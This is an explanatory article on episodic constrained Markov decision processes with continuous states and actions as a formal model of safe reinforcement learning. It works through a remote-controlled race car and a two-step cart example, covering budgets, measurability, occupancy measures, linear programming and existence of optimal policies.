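# Episodic constrained Markov decision processes with continuous states and actions: a model of safe online reinforcement learning

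## What problem does a constrained Markov decision process describe?

A constrained Markov decision process is a mathematical model of an agent that makes a sequence of decisions under uncertainty. The agent tries to collect as much reward as possible while keeping some other quantity, such as damage, delay or energy use, under a fixed limit. Operations researchers developed the model from the 1960s onward. Researchers later used it to define safe behaviour in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) describes maximising reward under such a constraint as a common approach to safety. In the episodic version, the agent acts for a fixed number of steps and then starts again. The version with continuous states and actions covers machines such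 as cars and robot arms, whose positions, speeds and controls can take any value within a range.

### States, actions and reward

In one task from *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* by Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), a remote-controlled race car has to reach a goal behind three tyres without hitting them. The car's controller runs at 60 steps a second. At each step, the agent (the program that drives the car) observes the *state*, which consists of the car's position, direction and speed. It then chooses an *action*, a pair of numbers for steering and throttle. The car moves to a new state that depends partly on chance, because wheels slip and commands arrive late. The agent also receives a *reward*, a number that measures how much the step served the task. Wendl and colleagues reward the car for the distance it gains towards the goal, add a bonus near the goal, and deduct a penalty for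 violent or jerky commands.

An ordinary Markov decision process consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the rewards, and a *transition kernel*, which gives a probability distribution over the next state for each state and action. Feinberg and Shwartz, in the *Introduction* to their *Handbook of Markov Decision Processes*, point out that such problems are hard because a decision brings an immediate gain or loss and also changes the situation in which all later decisions are made. For example, full throttle towards the goal earns the most reward in the next sixtieth of a second, but may leave the car going too fast to turn before it reaches the first tyre.

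What the agent needs is therefore a *policy*, a rule that chooses an action, or a distribution over actions, from the current state and step. One run of the task from a fresh start is an *episode*, and its fixed number of steps is the horizon H. The car's task divides into episodes of its own accord, since after each attempt somebody has to put the car back at the start; at 60 steps a second, a ten-second attempt has H = 600. The *return* is the total reward that the agent collects in one episode. The same policy earns different returns on different attempts, so the aim is to maximise the expected return, the average over all the runs that the policy could produce. (Wendl and colleagues write their theory with a discount factor, which makes later steps count for less, and cut the resulting endless runs into episodes. The fixed-horizon model counts all H steps in full.)

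Under the Markov assumption, as *An Analysis of non-Markov Automata Games* describes it, the probabilities of the next state and the expected reward depend only on the present state and the action taken there, not on earlier history. The assumption would fail if, for example, the car's motor weakened as it heated up and the state left out the temperature. Two situations that looked identical to the agent would then develop differently, depending on how hard the car had been working. The actual car has the same problem for two reasons. Its commands take effect with a delay, so its next movement depends partly on an earlier command. The deduction for jerky driving compares the present command with the previous one, so the reward also depends on the past.

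When the Markov property fails, the standard remedy is to enlarge the state. *Rewarding Behaviors* handles rewards that depend on history by adding just enough of that history to the state to make the problem an ordinary Markov decision process again. For the car, that means storing the last few commands along with position and speed. Whether the property holds is therefore partly the modeller's choice. In practice, people often apply reinforcement learning where it does not hold, and the reliability of any guarantee whose proof assumes it then depends on how well the state describes the system.

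Continuous states and actions make the problem much larger. If an engineer divides the car's two position coordinates, heading, speed, steering and throttle into 100 values each, there are 100⁶, or a trillion, combinations of state and action. Trying each one once, at 60 steps a second, would take more than 500 years. Researchers call a problem "tabular" if it is small enough to list every state and action in a table. Driving a car is too large a problem for that. The car almost never returns to exactly the same state, so its driver has to judge each new state by what happened in similar ones.

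### Cost and the budget

Nothing so far stops the agent from hitting tyres, if hitting them gets it to the goal sooner. The constrained model adds a second signal, the *cost*, which measures harm at each step. For the race car, Wendl and colleagues set the cost of a collision equal to the car's kinetic energy, so that a crash at speed costs more than a gentle touch, and they charge one further unit for each step outside the arena. The *budget* d is the most expected total cost that a policy may incur in an episode, and a policy that keeps to it is *feasible*. The whole problem then fits on one line:

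maximise E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_H] subject to E[c₁ + c₂ + … + c_H] ≤ d

Here r_h and c_h are the reward and the cost at step h, and E is the average over starting positions, chance events on the track and any randomness in the policy. Feinberg and Shwartz call a policy optimal if it is feasible and no other feasible policy does better on the main objective. Their definition allows any finite number of constraints, each with its own limit, but one is enough to show how the model works.

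Some invented figures make the definition concrete. Let the car choose among three policies, and recall that doubling the speed quadruples the kinetic energy.

| Policy | Expected return | Chance of hitting a tyre | Cost of a hit | Expected total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide detour around the tyres | 4 | none | – | 0 |
| Slowly through the gap | 7 | 1 in 10 | 2 | 0.2 |
| Through the gap at twice the speed | 10 | 1 in 5 | 8 | 1.6 |

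With a budget of 0.5, the fast policy earns the most but is infeasible, so the best feasible policy is the slow run through the gap. With a budget of 0, only the detour is feasible. With a budget of 2, all three policies are feasible and the constraint no longer affects the choice. The budget applies to the average cost, so a single run may exceed it. One slow run in ten costs 2, four times the budget of 0.5, but the other nine cost nothing, so the average is 0.2 and the slow policy is feasible.

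### Learning on the real system

If the agent knew the transition kernel, it could compute the best feasible policy before the car moved. In the *online* problem, it does not know the kernel and has to learn by driving. It revises its policy after each episode based on what happened, and any collisions during learning happen to the real car.

*Learning with Safety Constraints (2020)* analyses a method that samples every combination of state and action a set number of times before it computes a policy. The method requires that the agent can sample any state it chooses, and the paper gives two reasons why many applications do not permit this. The agent may be able to reach some states only by following a policy that leads there, and other states may be too dangerous to sample often. For example, an agent driving a car can learn how the car brakes at full speed just short of a tyre only by driving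 at full speed towards a tyre.

This problem applies to exploration in general. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety (2016)*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues describe exploration as taking actions that don't look ideal given what the agent knows, but that teach it something about its environment. These are the actions whose consequences the agent understands least. In an Atari game the worst outcome is a low score, but outside such toy settings the damage can be real. Amodei and colleagues add that more sophisticated exploration may make it worse, because an agent that consistently follows a bad plan over many steps can do more harm than one that acts at random.

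A learner that runs K episodes, using policy π_k in episode k, can meet the budget in two senses. It is safe *after* training if its final policy has an expected cost of at most d. It is safe *during* training if every policy from π₁ to π_K has an expected cost of at most d. For example, a learner that crashes the car in its first 300 episodes and then drives perfectly is safe after training but not during it.

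Which of these matters depends on where training takes place. In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Ray, Achiam and Amodei noted that researchers typically trained their agents mostly or entirely in simulation, where a crash harms nobody. In that case only safety after training matters, provided that the simulator resembles the world closely enough. They expected training to move into the real world, because some things, such as the way people and AI systems interact, are hard to simulate. When training happens on the real machine, safety matters as much in the early episodes as in the late ones. *OpenAI's Safety Gym (2019)*, which announced a set of test environments from the same project, gives the example of a self-driving car that learns to avoid accidents without having to experience them.

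The distinction also separates algorithms that nominally solve the same problem. Wendl and colleagues compare their method with several others, including two standard solvers for constrained Markov decision processes, CRPO and a primal-dual method. Both are designed to find a policy that stays within the budget, but neither guarantees that the policies tried during learning will do so. Wendl and colleagues want a guarantee that the policy's expected cost stays within the budget in every episode. They accept a return below the best possible while the agent learns, and prove a bound on the total return lost.

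This stricter demand applies even in the first episode, when the agent has no data of its own. An agent that starts with no knowledge can meet it only by luck, so the agent needs prior knowledge, and this need shapes most of the theory. Wendl and colleagues supply a cautious policy, obtained from a simulator or recorded data, that stays within the budget but earns a low return. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* had already suggested that demonstrations could provide such a baseline policy, with limits on how far the agent may stray from it while exploring.

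A constrained Markov decision process does not cover everything that can go wrong when a machine learns in public. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited (2024)* defines safe exploration as limiting the harm that arises from the learning process. It uses self-driving cars as its example because their makers advertise that they refine their software with data from vehicles already on the road. The US National Transportation Safety Board attributed one accident the paper discusses to the company's "inadequate safety culture", under which staff neglected written procedures. A budget on expected cost constrains what the learner does, but it does not affect whether anyone monitors the learner or acts when the cost rises.

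### From operations research to safe exploration

The unconstrained model came first. In the 1940s and early 1950s, several authors used dynamic programming on problems such as inventory control and statistical testing, and Richard Bellman then studied the method systematically. Dynamic programming works backwards from the last step and finds the best action in each state from the values already computed for the states that can follow. According to Feinberg and Shwartz, many experts regard Lloyd Shapley's work on stochastic games as the first study of Markov decision processes, because a stochastic game with a single player is a Markov decision process.

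Dynamic programming in this form needs a single objective. It usually fails when total cost is limited, because the risk a policy may take in one state depends on the cost it incurs in all the others. Linear programming, which maximises a weighted sum subject to linear inequalities, handles such limits much better, because each one just adds an inequality. Kallenberg (2012), in *Derman's book as inspiration*, traces the first linear programs for Markov decision processes to three papers of 1960. Derman and Klein (1965), in *Some Remarks on Finite Horizon Markovian Decision Models*, showed that linear programming also handles problems with a fixed number of steps, including those with so many side constraints that dynamic programming would be difficult. Kallenberg dates the proper study of the constrained model to a chapter of Cyrus Derman's 1970 book on finite-state problems.

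The standard reference in papers on safe reinforcement learning is Eitan Altman's 1999 monograph *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, which considers a single controller that minimises one cost while keeping others under given limits. Much of the motivation came from telecommunications. In *Applications of Markov Decision Processes in Communication Networks*, Altman explains that telephone networks once carried calls that all made the same demands, whereas the controller of a network for voice, video and data must decide which connections to admit when each kind needs a different capacity and tolerates different delays and losses. Such limits translate directly into budgets. However, Altman's monograph deals with finite state spaces, and the linear programs in Kallenberg's survey require known transition probabilities. A robot that learns while it operates has continuous states and does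 not know the transition probabilities in advance.

*Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes (2012)*, by Moldovan and Abbeel, is an early use of the model for exploration. They regard an agent as safe if it can always get back to where it has been, and they compute its exploration policy by solving a constrained Markov decision process. In one of their simulated grid worlds, an explorer that greedily heads for the unknown gets stuck on its third move. Their own explorer delays a move that it cannot yet show to be safe, and makes it after seeing more of the map.

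In 2019 Ray and colleagues proposed constrained reinforcement learning as the main formalism for safe exploration. *Constrained Upper Confidence Reinforcement Learning (2020)* aimed to satisfy the constraint throughout learning with high probability. *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs (2025)* describes safe exploration as well established for tabular problems but a major challenge for large ones. Gu, Yang and colleagues, in *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning*, likewise call the use of deep learning on high-dimensional, continuous constrained problems a relatively new area. The race car experiment by Wendl and colleagues is part of this newer work. They prove their guarantee for continuous states and actions, under assumptions about how smoothly the car's behaviour varies and how much is known in advance, and then let the physical car learn among the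 tyres.

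## What does each part of the tuple specify when states and actions are continuous?

To state the race car's problem exactly, an engineer has to specify eight things: the states S, the actions A, the horizon H, the transition kernels P, the rewards r, the costs c, the budget d and the distribution μ of starting states. A list in a fixed order is called a *tuple*, and this one is (S, A, H, P, r, c, d, μ). Papers differ in the letters and the order, and some leave parts out. *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same continuous model but keeps the budget outside the tuple as a separate threshold. When the states are few, each part is a finite set, a number or a table. Continuous states can't be listed in a table, so the definitions need some probability theory.

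A much simpler example than the race car is a cart that starts at position 0 on a straight track whose edge is at 1. At each step, the cart chooses a distance a between 0 and 1 to move forward, then slips forwards or backwards by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.1. It earns a reward of a, and it incurs a cost of 1 if its current position is beyond the edge. It moves twice, and its budget is 0.05.

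### States and actions

The cart's state is a position, so S is the real line. *Constrained discounted Markov decision processes with Borel state spaces* (Feinberg, Jaśkiewicz and Nowak, 2019) requires only that S and A be *Borel spaces*, a class that includes every ordinary region of n-dimensional space. It also lets the available actions A(s) depend on the state. For example, the cart might be unable to accelerate on a slope.

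On a continuous space, a distribution assigns probabilities to sets of states. Some subsets of the real line are so irregular that no consistent notion of length applies to them, and the usual method of finding a probability, as the area under a curve above the set, does not work for them. The theory therefore admits only *measurable* sets, which one can build from intervals by repeatedly taking complements and countable unions. A function is measurable if the set of points where it stays below any given level is a measurable set. Rewards, costs and policies must be measurable, because otherwise the expected total cost might not exist.

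Functions that engineers program are likely to be measurable. In a proof, however, a mathematician may define a policy by picking a best action separately in each of uncountably many states, and that policy may not be measurable even if every part of the problem is. *On Markov Decision Processes with Borel Spaces and an Average Cost Criterion* (2019) notes that in its very general setting there may be no policy that is measurable in the ordinary (Borel) sense, so it admits a wider class of policies.

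This is one reason why authors usually assume that A is *compact*, which in n-dimensional space means closed and bounded. If each A(s) is compact, Feinberg and colleagues can use a known theorem to show that a measurable choice of action exists. The other reason is that without compactness there may be no best action. Suppose the cart could move any distance up to, but not including, 1. Whatever distance it chose, a slightly longer move would earn more. If it could move any distance at all, its reward would have no upper limit. In *Classical Risk-Averse Control for a Finite-Horizon Borel Model*, Chapman and Smith (2021) study a related problem without a budget. They assume compact actions, continuous dynamics and bounded costs that take the lower value wherever they jump, and prove that some measurable policy attains the minimum. The cart's cost meets the condition on jumps because it is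 0 at the edge and jumps to 1 only beyond it.

Compactness is a natural assumption for actions, since motors and steering have limits, but a much less natural one for states. In *Posterior Sampling Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes for Continuous Control* (2026), Flynn, Watson and colleagues confine the actions to a ball of fixed radius but leave the state space unbounded, because Gaussian noise can in principle move the state any distance.

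### The horizon and the transition kernels

The cart moves twice, so H = 2. Each step h has a transition kernel P_h. In a tabular problem with 100 states and 10 actions, the kernel is a table of 100 × 10 × 100 = 100,000 probabilities. Even an infinitely long table would be useless for the cart, because the probability of landing at any exact position is zero. The cart's kernel instead gives probabilities for sets of positions, such as intervals. If the action is to move 0.5 from position 0, the cart lands between 0.4 and 0.6 about 68 per cent of the time.

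P_h(·|s,a) is therefore a *probability measure*, a function that gives every measurable set B of next states a probability P_h(B|s,a). The definition that Feinberg and colleagues use also requires P_h(B|s,a) to be a measurable function of s and a for each fixed B. This makes it possible to average over the current state and action as well as the next state.

Engineers seldom write down a measure directly. They write an equation of motion s′ = f(s,a) + w, in which f gives the intended next state and w is random noise. The equation defines a kernel:

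P_h(B|s,a) = probability that f(s,a) + w falls in B

To find the probability of B, one collects all the values of the noise that would carry the system into B and adds up their probability. Chapman and Smith use the same construction for any measurable function f(s,a,w), so that noise can enter in more complicated ways than by addition. If w is Gaussian with standard deviation σ in each direction, then P_h(·|s,a) is a Gaussian distribution centred on f(s,a). For the cart, f(s,a) = s + a and σ = 0.1, and the kernel has the density

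p(s′|s,a) = exp(−(s′ − s − a)² / 0.02) / (0.1 √(2π))

Measures can also describe next-state distributions that have no density. *Safe Score Matching* (2026) assumes deterministic dynamics, so the measure puts probability 1 on a single next state. A car that sometimes stops against a wall has a mixed distribution, with positive probability at the wall and the rest spread over positions away from it.

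According to *Weak Feller Property of Non-linear Filters* (2018), one can always rewrite the dynamics as the general equation with noise inside f. Assuming additive Gaussian noise, however, restricts the dynamics. For example, the random part of a car's movement must then have the same spread at walking pace as at full speed. Wendl and colleagues make this assumption in their theory, as do Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, who study safe learning with a fixed horizon.

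The form of the equation also determines how smoothly the kernel varies. If f is continuous, a small change in state or action makes a small change in the average of any bounded continuous function of the next state. *Near Optimality of Quantized Policies in Stochastic Control Under Weak Continuity Conditions* (2014) explains that this *weak continuity* needs no assumption about the noise, whereas stronger kinds usually need noise with a density. In the cart example, the probability of ending beyond the edge rises smoothly with Gaussian slip, but without slip it would jump from 0 to 1 as s + a passed 1.

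### Rewards, costs, budget and start

The reward r_h(s,a) and the cost c_h(s,a) are measurable functions that assign a number to each state and action at step h. Authors usually assume both are bounded, so that every expectation is finite. If the cost at each step lies between 0 and C_max, the total lies between 0 and H·C_max, and a budget above H·C_max excludes no policy. Feinberg and colleagues also treat unbounded rewards, which are common in economic models, but need further conditions to keep the expected sums finite.

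The starting state is drawn from the distribution μ. Some papers fix a single starting state, as with the cart, so μ puts all its probability on one point. Others let the starting state vary, and the budget then applies to the average over all starts. If half of the race car's starting positions led to an expected cost of zero and the other half to twice the budget, the policy would still be feasible.

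Papers also differ in how much of the tuple the learner knows. Flynn and colleagues assume a known reward function and unknown dynamics. *Provably Efficient RL for Linear MDPs under Instantaneous Safety Constraints* (2025), by Roknilamouki, Ghosh and colleagues, assumes that the reward and cost functions are also unknown and that the learner gets only noisy observations of both.

### Policies, trajectories and value functions

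A policy for H steps is a list π = (π₁, …, π_H). Each π_h is a kernel from states to actions, meaning that for each state s, π_h(·|s) is a probability measure on A. A deterministic policy puts all the probability on one action. The policy has to depend on the step because the same state can require different actions early and late in an episode. Vignola and colleagues acknowledge this dependence but omit the step from their notation for brevity. Alternatively, adding the step number to the state lets a single rule cover the whole episode.

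The starting distribution, the policy and the kernels together determine the probability of every set of possible episodes. In the usual notation, where ds stands for a small region around s, the distribution of a trajectory is the product

μ(ds₁) π₁(da₁|s₁) P₁(ds₂|s₁,a₁) π₂(da₂|s₂) … P_{H−1}(ds_H|s_{H−1},a_{H−1}) π_H(da_H|s_H)

The product follows the order of events in an episode. The first state is drawn at random, the policy selects an action, the next state is drawn at random, and so on until the last action. The product contains H policies but only H − 1 transition kernels, because it leaves out the state that follows the last action. Flynn and colleagues do not sample that state in their description of an episode.

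One could compute the expected cost as a single integral over all trajectories, but for the race car's 600 steps it would have thousands of dimensions. Value functions break it into steps. The reward value V_h^r(s) is the reward that the policy expects to collect from step h to the end if it is in state s at step h. Setting V_{H+1}^r = 0 and working backwards gives

V_h^r(s) = ∫_A [ r_h(s,a) + ∫_S V_{h+1}^r(s′) P_h(ds′|s,a) ] π_h(da|s)

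The inner integral averages the later reward over the next state, and the outer one averages over the actions that the policy might choose. The cost value V_h^c obeys the same recursion with c_h in place of r_h. A final average over the start turns the whole problem into

maximise ∫ V₁^r(s) μ(ds) subject to ∫ V₁^c(s) μ(ds) ≤ d

The recursion only evaluates a given policy. Its integrals rarely have exact solutions for realistic dynamics, so programs estimate them from simulated episodes or fit an approximate value function to data.

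The budget limits only the average cost value at the start. At later steps, V_h^c(s) can exceed d in unlucky states. If the cart is at position 1.05 after its first move, the cost value there is 1, twenty times the budget, but the policy may still be feasible.

### The cart's best policy

The cart's problem is small enough to solve by hand. Its tuple consists of S = ℝ, A = [0,1], H = 2, the Gaussian kernel above, r(s,a) = a, c(s,a) = 1 if s > 1 and 0 otherwise, d = 0.05, and a μ that puts all its probability on position 0.

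The cost recursion starts from V₃^c = 0. At step 2, the cost depends only on the cart's position, so V₂^c(s) is 1 beyond the edge and 0 elsewhere. At step 1, the cart is at 0 and incurs no cost, so its expected total cost is the probability that the first move carries it past the edge. If the first action is a₁, the next position is Gaussian with mean a₁ and standard deviation 0.1.

A Gaussian variable exceeds its mean by more than 1.645 standard deviations 5 per cent of the time. To keep the probability of passing the edge at 0.05 or less, the cart has to aim at least 1.645 × 0.1 short of it:

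a₁ ≤ 1 − 1.645 × 0.1 ≈ 0.836

The second action has no effect on the total cost, because the cost at step 2 depends on the cart's position before the second move, and the sum ends at that step. The agent therefore chooses a₂ = 1, which gives a return of 1.836.

| First action | Probability of being beyond the edge at step 2 | Return with a₂ = 1 | Within the budget of 0.05? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.001 | 1.7 | yes |
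| 0.8 | 0.023 | 1.8 | yes |
| 0.836 | 0.05 | 1.836 | yes, just |
| 0.9 | 0.16 | 1.9 | no |
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 | no |

Without the budget, the cart would choose 1 both times, for a return of 2, and would be past the edge at step 2 half the time. The budget therefore lowers its return by 0.164. Choosing the first action at random would not help, because the probability of passing the edge rises more and more steeply as a₁ approaches 1. A mixture of shorter and longer moves is therefore riskier than a single move of the same average length.

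### Costs after the horizon

Under the best policy, the cart's average position after the second move is 1.836, almost six standard deviations past the edge. The cart leaves the track in practically every episode, yet the policy's expected cost is still exactly 0.05. The policy is the correct solution for the tuple as written, but the tuple does not describe what the engineer wanted.

The same gap can occur in any fixed-horizon model whose costs depend on the state. Vignola and colleagues, for instance, sum costs from step 0 to step T − 1, which leaves out the cost of the state that the last action produces at step T. This misses only the last action's effect if the system is a cart without momentum, but if it is a car that needs half a second to stop, at 60 steps a second, the last 30 or so actions can lead to a crash that isn't counted. A learner that maximises return therefore has an incentive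 to drive fast in those steps.

Adding a *terminal cost*, a function of the final state alone, to the costs of all the steps repairs the model. Chapman and Smith include one in their definition of total cost. In the recursion, V_{H+1}^c becomes the terminal cost instead of zero, and everything else stays the same.

If the cart also incurs a cost of 1 for being beyond the edge after its second move, its best return falls from 1.836 to about 0.84. The slips average zero, so the expected return equals the expected final position, which now has to stay short of the edge. One policy that achieves this first moves 0.4, then chooses a₂ = 0.836 − s₂, where s₂ is the position it has reached. The second move corrects for the first slip, so only the last slip can still carry the cart over the edge. Two moves fixed in advance could add up to only 0.767, because both slips would then affect the final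 position.

An engineer can get the same result without a new element in the tuple, either by adding a step H + 1 at which every action has zero reward and the usual cost, or by adding the expected terminal cost to the cost of the last action. In the cart example, the second method makes the cost at step 2 account for the probability that the cart's second move takes it over the edge. This method requires the kernel, which an online learner does not know, whereas the extra step only requires the learner to observe the state it ends in.

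The terminal cost for a vehicle with momentum must depend on more than its final position. A race car that is still on the track at step H but heading for a tyre at full speed can crash just after the episode ends. Its terminal cost would have to estimate what happens next, for example the expected cost of braking to a halt from its final state. *Online Markov Decision Processes with Terminal Law Constraints* (Marin Moreno, Brégère and colleagues, 2026) goes further and constrains the distribution of the final state.

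### Variants of the model

Many papers state the constraint as a minimum. In *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs*, each step yields a utility u_h(s,a) between 0 and 1, and the expected total must be at least b. If costs also lie between 0 and 1, setting u_h = 1 − c_h and b = H − d gives the same feasible policies and the same safety margins. The cart would earn a utility of 1 for each step on the track and need an expected total of at least 1.95. If costs run up to C_max instead, the costs and the budget must first be divided by C_max, which divides the margin by C_max too. This matters when comparing guarantees that depend on the margin.

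Rozada, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Deterministic Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Continuous-Space Constrained MDPs*, absorb the threshold b into the utility. In their discounted model, the utility t steps after the start has weight γᵗ, for some γ below 1. They subtract (1 − γ)b from the utility at every step, so the constraint now requires the new discounted total to be at least zero. With a fixed horizon H, subtracting b/H at each step does the same.

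Discounting changes the problem itself by giving later rewards and costs less weight. With γ = 0.99, a crash 300 steps (five seconds) into the race car's drive counts a twentieth as much as a crash at the start. The steps that Wendl and colleagues cut off matter little if the episode is long. After 600 steps at γ = 0.99, the remaining discounted cost is at most 0.24·C_max, out of a possible total of 100·C_max. To convert a discounted problem to a fixed horizon, one multiplies the reward and cost at step h by γ^(h−1) and lowers the budget by the largest possible remainder, γ^H·C_max/(1 − γ). Any policy that meets the lower budget then also meets the original one, however it behaves after step H.

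*Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (2025) guarantees safety at all times, without resets, but bounds the loss of reward only over a finite horizon.

When a model has several budgets, a single limit on the sum of the costs does not enforce each budget. If a car has a budget of 0.5 for collisions and 10 for energy, a limit of 10.5 on the sum would allow a collision cost well above 0.5 when energy use is low. A safe single constraint is to divide each cost by its own budget and require the expected sum of these ratios to be at most 1. If the costs are never negative, this keeps each one within its budget, but it also excludes policies that come close to several limits at once.

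Some authors let the cost depend only on the state, which is a special case of a cost on state-action pairs. One can also convert a cost on state-action pairs to a cost on states by storing the action from step h in the state at step h + 1 and assigning the cost to that state. Each cost is then incurred one step late, so the last action's cost must be included as a terminal cost.

How the cost function measures a violation matters, as well as which variables it depends on. *Safe Score Matching* measures how far a state exceeds a limit. It describes the usual budget on the total of these amounts, then replaces that budget with a limit at every step. For the cart, the cost would be the distance past the edge, max(s − 1, 0). A full first move of 1 would then have an expected cost of 0.04, so the budget of 0.05 would no longer restrict the cart. When each step beyond the edge had a cost of 1,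 the same budget limited the first move to 0.836.

The name "constrained Markov decision process" also covers problems without a budget on total cost. *Kernel-Based Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses it for a model with a set of unsafe states and a time limit that requires the probability of entering the set within that time to be at most δ. To express this as a budget, one adds a marker to the state that records whether the system has already been unsafe, and assigns a cost of 1 only to the first entry. The expected cost is then the probability of ever entering, and the budget is d = δ. Without the marker, the budget would apply to the expected number of unsafe steps, which is never smaller than the probability of entering, so the constraint would be stricter.

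Roknilamouki and colleagues use nearly the same tuple as the budgeted model, but require c_h(s,a) ≤ τ at every step. The budgeted model can also express this requirement exactly, with a cost of 1 for each step that breaks the limit and a budget of 0. Since the cost is never negative, an expected total of zero means that violations have probability zero. Their learner can meet this limit because it sees the state before it acts and, by assumption, every state has a known safe action. The cart could not meet a budget of 0 because Gaussian noise is unbounded. Even if it chose a₁ = 0, it would slip past the edge with probability about 1 in 10²³.

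## Does a best policy within the budget exist, and what form does it take?

The cart's problem was small enough to solve by hand and had a best policy. Other problems may have none, because the returns of the feasible policies can approach a limit that none of them reaches. Whether this happens depends on the actions, kernels, rewards and costs in the tuple. Mathematicians determine whether a best policy exists by describing each policy through the states and actions it visits.

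### Occupancy measures

The *occupancy measure* of a policy is the distribution of the state-action pairs that the policy visits at each step of an episode. For a set B of states and a set D of actions,

q_h(B × D) = probability that s_h is in B and a_h is in D

Under the cart's best policy, for example, q₁ puts all its probability on the pair (0, 0.836), while q₂ spreads over positions around 0.836, each paired with the action 1. The expected reward at step h is the average of r_h under q_h, and the same holds for the cost. Hence

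expected return = Σ_h ∫ r_h(s,a) q_h(ds,da)

expected total cost = Σ_h ∫ c_h(s,a) q_h(ds,da)

Both are linear in q. If one occupancy measure lies halfway between two others, its return and its cost lie halfway between theirs.

Policies themselves do not average in this way. Suppose a car drives towards a tyre and steers left or right at each of two steps. Two moves in the same direction take it round the tyre, but one move each way brings it back to the middle, where it hits the tyre at a cost of 1. "Always left" and "always right" both have cost 0. If the car averages the two policies by steering left with probability one half at each step, it hits the tyre half the time, so its expected cost is 0.5. With a budget of 0.2, the average of these two feasible policies is therefore infeasible. The feasible policies do not form a *convex* set, one that contains the whole segment between any two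 of its points, so the standard guarantees of convex optimisation do not apply to them.

Averaging the two occupancy measures gives a different result. Half the episodes now go left twice, the other half go right twice, and the cost stays at zero. The policy that produces this average follows from conditional probability:

π_h(D|s) = q_h(ds × D) / q_h(ds × A)

At step 1 this policy steers left half the time. At step 2, if the car is left of centre, it always steers left, because only the "always left" policy brought the car there. The policy therefore makes only one random choice per episode, at step 1.

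The same division shows that an agent cannot improve its expected return or expected cost by remembering the past. Expected return and expected cost depend only on q_h, and for every policy, even one that depends on the full history of the episode, there is a policy that depends only on the current state and step and has the same q_h at every step. Piunovskiy and Zhang (2023) cite this result, known as the Derman–Strauch lemma, in *Extreme occupation measures in Markov decision processes with a cemetery*.

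### The problem as a linear programme

A list of distributions q₁, …, q_H is the occupancy measure of some policy if probability flows through it correctly. The states at step 1 must follow μ, and the probability of being in a set B at step h + 1 must equal the probability that the kernel sends there from step h. The whole problem then becomes

maximise Σ_h ∫ r_h(s,a) q_h(ds,da)

subject to

Σ_h ∫ c_h(s,a) q_h(ds,da) ≤ d

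q₁(B × A) = μ(B) for every measurable B

q_{h+1}(B × A) = ∫ P_h(B|s,a) q_h(ds,da) for every measurable B and h = 1, …, H − 1

q_h ≥ 0 for every h

The objective and constraints are all linear in q, so this is a linear programme with a convex feasible set. Dividing its solution as above gives a best policy.

In a tabular problem with 100 states and 10 actions, the programme has 1,000 unknowns and 100 flow equations for each step, plus a single inequality for the budget. An ordinary computer can solve it. In a continuous problem, the unknowns are measures, and there is one flow equation for every measurable set. Costa and Dufour (2018), in *A Linear Programming Formulation for Constrained Discounted Continuous Control*, derive an infinite-dimensional programme of this kind for systems that move smoothly between random jumps. Dufour and Piunovskiy (2013), in *The Expected Total Cost Criterion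 for Markov Decision Processes under Constraints*, show that if the programme for undiscounted total cost has an optimal solution, then under technical conditions some randomised policy is optimal for the original problem.

Standard solvers cannot handle infinitely many unknowns, and a learner that does not know P_h cannot write down the flow equations. The programme is still useful in theory because it turns questions about best policies into questions about the geometry of a convex set.

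### When a best policy exists

Feinberg and colleagues proved the main existence theorem for continuous spaces. It covers discounted problems with any finite number of constraints, under either of two sets of conditions. The table restates these conditions for a reward to maximise and costs to limit. An *upper semicontinuous* function takes the higher value wherever it jumps, and a *lower semicontinuous* one takes the lower value.

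| | Weak version | Setwise version |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | each A(s) is compact, and limits of allowed actions remain allowed as the state varies | each A(s) is compact, and the allowed state-action pairs form a Borel set |
| Kernel | the average of any bounded continuous function of the next state is continuous in s and a together | the probability of every measurable set is continuous in a, for each fixed s |
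| Reward | upper semicontinuous in s and a together | upper semicontinuous in a, for each fixed s |
| Costs | lower semicontinuous in s and a together | lower semicontinuous in a, for each fixed s |

The theorem also assumes that at least one feasible policy exists and that its expected reward is not minus infinity. Rewards may be unbounded above, provided that they are bounded by some function of the state whose expected values are uniformly bounded over all policies. This last requirement holds automatically if the rewards are bounded above and the costs below. Under these conditions, there is an optimal *stationary* policy, meaning one that uses the same rule at every step. The policy may randomise.

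The proof treats each policy as a probability distribution over whole trajectories. Under either column of conditions, these distributions form a compact set, so any sequence of policies has a subsequence whose distributions converge to that of an actual policy. By semicontinuity, the expected reward cannot drop at the limit and the expected costs cannot rise. Feinberg and colleagues apply this to a sequence of feasible policies whose returns approach the highest possible value. The limiting policy meets every budget and attains that value. They then replace it with a stationary policy that has the same occupancy measure.

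Without these conditions, a best feasible policy may not exist. This happens in the cart example if there is no random slip and the cost of 1 applies at the edge as well as beyond it. First moves of 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999 incur no cost and, followed by a second move of 1 that also incurs none, earn returns ever closer to 2. Only a first move of exactly 1 could earn 2, but it incurs a cost of 1, so no feasible policy is best. This example violates the weak version, because the cost takes its higher value at the jump. Restoring the random slip removes the problem, because the cart then lands exactly on the edge with probability zero. The setwise version, which places no condition on how the cost varies with the state, covers this case.

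A jump in the kernel is harder to fix. Suppose the motor cuts out at any command of 0.8 or more, leaving the cart where it is, and the reward is the position at step 2. Commands just below 0.8 give an average reward just under 0.8, but a command of 0.8 gives a reward of 0. Adding slip doesn't help, because the average landing point still jumps at 0.8. In both examples, feasible policies come arbitrarily close to the limiting return, so an engineer loses little in practice. If no policy is feasible, as for the cart with Gaussian slip and a budget of 0, the engineer has to change the budget or the machine.

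### From discounting to a fixed horizon

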